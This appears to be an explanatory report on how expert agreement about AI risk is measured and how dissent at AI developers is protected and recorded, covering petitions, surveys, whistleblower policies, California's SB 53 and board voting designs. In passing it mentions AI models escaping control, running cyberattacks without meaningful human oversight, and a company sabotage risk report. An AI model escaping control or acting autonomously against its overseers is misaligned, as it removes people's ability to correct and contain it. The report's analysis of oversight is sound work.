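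The sentence contained no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign it, even if they disagreed about whether to build the technology at all. The statement made it much harder to dismiss concern about extinction as a fringe opinion, which was a large part of its purpose. But it couldn't show how common the concern was among AI researchers or how much anyone should give up to reduce the risk.

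### Agreement in a paper and in an official report

A longer text can give reasons that outsiders can check. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 others from universities, companies and nonprofits published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper concludes from "preliminary evidence" that automated AI research could cause such an explosion, in which years of progress happen within months or less.

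The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Hinton and Bengio. People who thought the idea was nonsense are unlikely to have joined, so the co-authors agree with one another just as the signatories of a petition do. Unlike with a petition, a sceptic can examine their argument.

For example, part of it depends on r, which measures whether a growing workforce of AI researchers would outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

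In a note at the end, however, Chan and colleagues give 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three estimates. Two of these ranges include values at which progress would fade. They also acknowledge that growing computing power may have inflated the estimates, and that the limited data are evidence against an explosion if experiments need more computing power as models grow. A reader can accept all of this and still think an explosion unlikely.

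Their recommendations are cautious too. Most are measures that policymakers "should consider", such as requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. Co-authors can all agree that policymakers should consider such a law even if they disagree about whether it is worth passing.

Other work shows the disagreement more clearly. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found them divided. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, reports no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It adds that new data may not settle the matter, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. This disagreement helps explain why a joint paper on the subject would agree only on the word "could".

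The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, uses a more formal process. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. A separate group of writers decides what the report says, so a panel member may be named in it without agreeing with every sentence. The writers can also describe competing positions instead of looking for wording that hides a dispute. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

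Describing the different positions reveals more about disagreement than a single sentence that everyone can sign. But it doesn't show how many experts hold each position, so a view held by 3% can look as common as one held by 60%. The writers also decide which positions to include. Governments may nominate people whose views suit them, although a panel from more than 30 countries and organisations is harder for any one of them to control than a board is for the company that appoints it.

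These statements also have many authors and signatories in common. Six of the September paper's 22 authors also co-wrote the 2026 international report, and at least four signed "Pacing the Frontier". Treating the three documents as the views of separate groups of experts would count these people more than once.

Affiliations can mislead as well. Dawn Song appears in the paper under the University of California, Berkeley, and on the petition as a vice-president at Meta. Ben Bariach appears under Oxford in the paper and Microsoft on the petition. People can hold two posts, and nothing suggests that either was hiding one. But a reader who used the paper's affiliations to separate academics from company employees would count both as academics and miss their jobs at Meta and Microsoft.

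### What surveys add

A survey asks everyone in a defined group, or a random sample of it, the same questions, and it counts the people who answer "no". In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited predictions from about 18,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied, and the results appeared in a journal in 2026.

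Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. This is much better evidence that the concern was widespread than the one-sentence statement is, because respondents who were less concerned could answer with a low number instead of staying silent.

The low response rate still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 40% of respondents hold some view. If none of the people who didn't reply hold it, the true share is 6%, and if all of them do, it is 91%. Both extremes are implausible, but a moderate bias matters too. If people who hold the view are twice as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share p satisfies

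2p / (2p + (1 − p)) = 0.4,

which gives p = 25%.

AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried and unworried researchers within each group may have replied at different rates, and nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't answer. The results also depend on who was invited. Publishing at a leading conference doesn't make someone an expert on the risks of language models, and some of the company researchers who know the most about unreleased models publish little.

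Wording affects surveys as much as petitions. In one survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The two questions aren't identical, since society might keep some human workers even if machines could do their jobs better, but it's hard to explain a 69-year gap that way. A petitioner could have chosen whichever question gave the more convenient answer. The survey results include both, so readers can see how unstable the forecasts are.

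By the time the survey appeared in a journal, its answers were more than two years old. The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this delay by surveying a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and experienced forecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round held in April and May 2026. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

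Someone who read only "Pacing the Frontier", published about two months after that round, might have expected an earlier date. The petition and the panel's forecasts are compatible, because AI could automate AI research long before it could do every other desk job. But the forecasts show that the petition's urgency is not a reliable guide to what experts in general expect. Because the forecasts have dates, the institute can later check who was right.

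## How can disagreement be protected and recorded?

People who doubt a model's safety need to be able to object without risking their jobs or savings, and someone has to record their objections before the decision. Since 2024, a California law and pressure from former employees have made it safer to object. Developers still publish very little about who objected or why.

### Why silence is hard to read

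When nobody at a company objects to a release, everyone may agree with it, or the people who disagree may fear their manager, have signed a contract that forbids criticism, or have left.

Suppose ten employees would know if a model had a serious fault, and none would object to a sound model. If objecting is risky, each might report the fault with probability 0.05. All ten would then stay silent about a faulty model 60% of the time, so silence is only 1.7 times as likely for a sound model as for a faulty one. If objecting is safe and each would report the fault with probability 0.3, silence is 35 times as likely for a sound model as for a faulty one.

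These figures assume that the ten decide independently, but a contract that binds them all could silence everyone at once. If the chance of that is 20%, the ratio falls from 35 to about 4.5.

Ignorance of a reporting policy can keep employees from raising problems, just as fear can. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy on reporting problems.

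### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what departing employees could say about the company. According to Longterm Wiki, those who criticised it risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents.

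Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, employees who had read it had a strong reason to keep quiet. Altman's reply is evidence that the company punished nobody, but the clause may still have deterred employees from speaking out.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers filed a separate complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made workers give up their right to whistleblower compensation and could penalise them for taking concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. It also said it had removed the non-disparagement terms, which ban criticism, from its departure process, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*.

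Silence or praise from people who left OpenAI before these changes is weak evidence that they were satisfied. Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also promises that anyone who signs an agreement with a non-disparagement clause may disclose that the clause exists. Otherwise, outsiders could mistake silence required by a contract for satisfaction.

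### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it, according to TechYes' *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. The signers wanted anonymous channels to a company's board and to regulators, a culture that accepts criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*.

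The letter contained few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentions that the signers' agreements may have prevented them from revealing more. This may well be true, but a reader couldn't tell apart signers who had serious evidence they couldn't share and signers who had only a general unease. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had also set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

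A hotline whose reports go back to the company meets only part of the signers' demand. Their request to protect people who go public is harder to grant, because an employee could reveal trade secrets or the details of a biological weapon. One compromise is to protect public disclosure when other routes have failed. EU law does roughly this, as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains in an appendix for European staff. The law may protect someone who goes to the press if an earlier report led to no appropriate action, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would probably bring retaliation.

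### Departures and their reasons

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned soon after and cited similar concerns, according to TechYes. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Both Leike and Krueger knew the company from the inside and gave up good jobs, so their stated reasons deserve some weight, but outsiders can't use either statement to check a particular decision.

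Sutskever left the same month, for reasons that remain unclear. His vote to dismiss Altman six months earlier might suggest that he left in protest, but he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Such praise from a departing employee was also weak evidence, because the exit agreements were still in the news that month.

The same caution applies to departures in 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, mentions "leadership exits" at the time OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team. People have many reasons to leave a company that is about to sell shares, including better offers elsewhere. Some departures are also involuntary, as when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

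When reviewers leave, for whatever reason, the apparent level of agreement changes. Suppose four of ten reviewers doubt a company's safety practices and three of the four leave. The share of doubters falls from 40% to 14%, although nobody has changed their mind. A company could keep some record of the leavers' views by having someone outside their department conduct exit interviews and pass a summary to the directors, though leavers who want a good reference may still hold back criticism.

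### Where employees can take a concern

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic and xAI reported having policies that were not public. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

Anthropic has since published its rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though AIWI notes that they don't cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and the report normally goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Under the current policy, they can instead send it to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the reporter from retaliation, and update the board every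 quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate.

Letting employees bypass the RSO fixes an obvious flaw, since few people would report an official to that same official. A narrower problem remains when an employee believes that Anthropic is following its policy but that a model is dangerous anyway, because there is then no breach to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a general forum for safety suggestions and an emergency system for harmful uses of its products. Neither guarantees that directors will hear about the concern.

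OpenAI's policy is broader and accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm. Staff can report anonymously through its Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The company's Compliance team manages the line and can reply without learning the reporter's identity. Employees may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first.

OpenAI treats safety concerns differently from allegations of misconduct. An allegation of fraud or an intentional breach of safety policy, for example, can lead to an investigation with documents and interviews, and the person who reported it normally gets an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they did, or pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee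 (SSC). OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

The distinction is reasonable for honest disagreements, because Compliance shouldn't overrule biologists about biology. It works less well when managers misread a safety rule in good faith. The policy lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, so an employee who disputed how OpenAI interpreted its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex might have received only the lighter review.

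According to AIWI, company policies like these usually give employees no rights they can enforce in court. The group also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell their employer first, so this figure doesn't mean that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator.

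Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a more trusted contact for employees. It could take an employee's case to the directors and advise the employee on getting legal help. They warn that the task is delicate and that a board without relevant experience could easily make things worse.

### Whom California's law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such employees have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not stop them from reporting it or punish them for doing so. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered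 colleague with power to deal with the problem, but not reports to journalists.

An older California law protects all employees, covered or not, who report a violation of the law to the government or to a superior. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, this protection extends to any employee who reports a breach of the framework.

Under the California bill, employees who fear that a model could help someone kill thousands may have different protections depending on their jobs. A biologist on the safety team is protected when reporting the danger, even if the company has broken no rule. A product engineer may be protected only when reporting a violation. A contractor hired to attack the model's safeguards probably has neither protection. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

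The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers the lack of protection for contractors a serious gap, since developers often use them to test for dangers. Outside evaluators, whose contracts already limit what they can publish, get no protection from retaliation either. The institute also finds it unclear who is covered. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team.

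The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the law's protection. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only certain kinds of incident count. These include a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count, however large. Employees can rarely estimate such harms with confidence, so some may say nothing because they are unsure whether the law would protect them.

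Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't automatically receive it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps the employee, because managers can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

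The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for these companies, but a lawsuit could cost them far more. The institute finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, so it is less clear what happens to the warning itself.

| Channel | What it covers | Who receives the report | Who hears about it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance process | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The RSO or another executive; a director if the RSO is the subject | The board, every quarter |
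| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Misconduct and safety concerns | Compliance | Senior leaders, SAG or the SSC, if Compliance passes it on |
| SB 53's internal channel | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 | The company decides | The reporter monthly; officers and directors quarterly |
| Report to California's attorney general | The same, for covered employees | The attorney general | Legislators and the governor, as anonymised totals |

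These channels mostly serve people who think something has already gone wrong. Changing who reviews and how they vote could bring out doubts earlier.

### Private first votes

A reviewer who hears three colleagues approve a model may follow them or keep quiet. To prevent this, each reviewer could give a secretary a written verdict before any discussion, with an estimate of the probability that the model is safe enough and the main reason for that estimate. The group would then discuss the model and vote again, and the secretary would keep both results.

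FDA committees agreed unanimously less often after members began voting simultaneously instead of in turn. But members still voted after a discussion, so this is more direct evidence for simultaneous voting than for voting before anyone speaks.

An early vote can record disagreement that a final count would hide. If a panel moves from 3–2 to 5–0 during the discussion, readers need to know whether the two dissenters learned something or gave in. Asking them to write down why they switched takes a few minutes. The main drawback of an early vote is that people may defend a position more stubbornly once they have written it down.

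Schuett and colleagues point out that board members may abstain because they mildly disapprove but don't want to oppose a decision openly, so four approvals and an abstention shouldn't be announced as unanimity. They also warn that requiring a high majority biases a board towards inaction. The effect on safety depends on the default. Failing to reach a two-thirds majority delays a model if the vote is needed to release it, but lets the release go ahead if the vote is needed to delay it.

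### Published counts and minority opinions

A company that announces only that its advisers "supported" a launch can conceal a narrow vote or a strong objection. Publishing the vote count and a short statement from the minority would prevent this. Meta's Oversight Board sends minutes to its members within a week but doesn't publish them, according to Schuett and colleagues, while Axon's board published two annual reports. Axon paused its drone project only after its board had objected in public, but one episode isn't enough to show that published dissents lead to better decisions.

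Publishing dissent has drawbacks. A minority opinion about a biology model could help an attacker, and members may stop voicing half-formed doubts if they expect to see them in print. Some might also dissent only to protect their reputation in case something goes wrong.

A board could publish its vote counts and edited reasons after the release, and identify each member by a permanent number instead of a name. Readers could then see whether the same person always objects. A refusal from a member who approved the last 19 models is a much stronger warning than one from a member who refused all 19. The company would still know who each member is, so the numbers protect members from public attacks more than from their employer. A deadline of two days for minority statements would limit the delay.

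### Criteria fixed in advance

If staff choose the standard after seeing the results, they can choose one that the model meets. OpenAI published its requirements for Critical safeguards together with its finding that GPT-6 Astra met them, and Anthropic set no pass mark for its survey of 16 employees. Outsiders couldn't rule out that either company adjusted its standard to fit the results, though neither necessarily did.

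Fixed criteria can also be wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they could miss new dangers or be too cautious. It also said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons not to fix the tests in advance, but a company can still write down, before each round of results, which findings would make it withhold the model. Staff could change the list later if they dated the change and gave a reason.

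SB 53 already requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Extending this requirement to individual releases would cost little money, but it would occasionally delay a release when a model fails a criterion that turns out to be badly chosen and someone has to defend the exception.

### Outside nominations and fixed terms

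Private votes can't help much if the company has chosen only people who agree with it. The best evidence for having someone other than the company make the appointments is the Gujarat trial, in which auditors became more truthful after polluters stopped choosing and paying them. However, the trial changed several things at once.

Taking even some of the appointments away from the company would still help. In the earlier example, 8 of 20 experts favoured release, and a company that knew their views could always assemble a unanimous panel of five. If it could pick only three, all supporters, and a neutral body drew the other two by lot from the remaining 17, the panel would include at least one opponent 93% of the time. The company would keep its majority, but somebody would probably make the case against release.

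Outside nominators have their own biases, and a university or charity may know less about AI than the developer does. Every outsider also needs vetting and could leak information. Meta tried to make its Oversight Board more independent by funding a trust several years ahead, which then paid for the board. But Meta chose the trustees, who appoint the board's members. Schuett and colleagues prefer this kind of indirect funding because a company can use direct payment as leverage.

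Fixed terms protect members. Members of OpenAI's SAG lack this protection, so someone who makes an unwelcome recommendation could lose their place at the yearly reappointment. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Whoever controls renewal has some influence over the member, so a single longer term would be safer, but the board would lose experienced people in a field that has few.

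The argument for fixed terms rests more on incentives than on measured results. Fixed terms would also make departures easier to interpret. Outsiders can't tell why two members disappeared from OpenAI's well-being council, but they would have known what to ask if both had left partway through a published term. Fixed terms don't prevent a company from abolishing the whole board, as happened to DeepMind Health's reviewers.

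### An assigned critic

In a close team, the person who raises a doubt can seem disloyal. Giving someone the job of arguing against release removes that stigma and makes sure decision-makers hear the strongest case against it. Similarly, one of Anthropic's own teams wrote a critique of the company's 2025 sabotage report, and Anthropic's policy now requires staff to look for weaknesses in every risk report.

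The critic is required to object, so only the critic's arguments count as evidence, and the critic shouldn't have a vote. A critic who privately agrees with the launch may also make a weak case that leaves the others more confident. It would be better to choose someone with real doubts, if anyone has them, and give that person time and access to the raw results.

A company can test its critics, like its other reviewers, by planting faults for them to find. It should also watch for colleagues who stop looking for faults because that is now the critics' job.

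### An internal audit team that reports to the board

Schuett and colleagues say internal audit could be an "independent ally" for directors, because auditors know the company but don't run the projects they examine. They expect such reviews by an ethics board to add little if the company has a good audit team, but a lot if it has none. Part-time advisers may lack the time and skills for these reviews.

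Auditors could select a developer's past releases at random and compare the raw test results with the summary the chief executive received. They could also check whether staff had set the criteria before the tests and whether every written objection had reached the people who decided. If 3 of the last 30 approvals had left out an objection, a random sample of ten would have a 72% chance of including at least one of them.

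Internal auditors can check safety reviewers independently only if the board or its risk committee hires the head of audit, sets that person's pay and receives the findings directly. If the chief executive controls these things, the auditors are no more independent than the reviewers they are checking. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't specify who conducts them or whether the directors see the results.

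Audit is slow and often unpopular, and people who expect auditors to read their messages may put less in writing. It also needs staff who understand AI well enough to notice a misleading summary, and most of them could earn more building models. An auditor without that knowledge can still establish that someone raised an objection and that it never reached the chief executive, without having to judge whether the objection was right.
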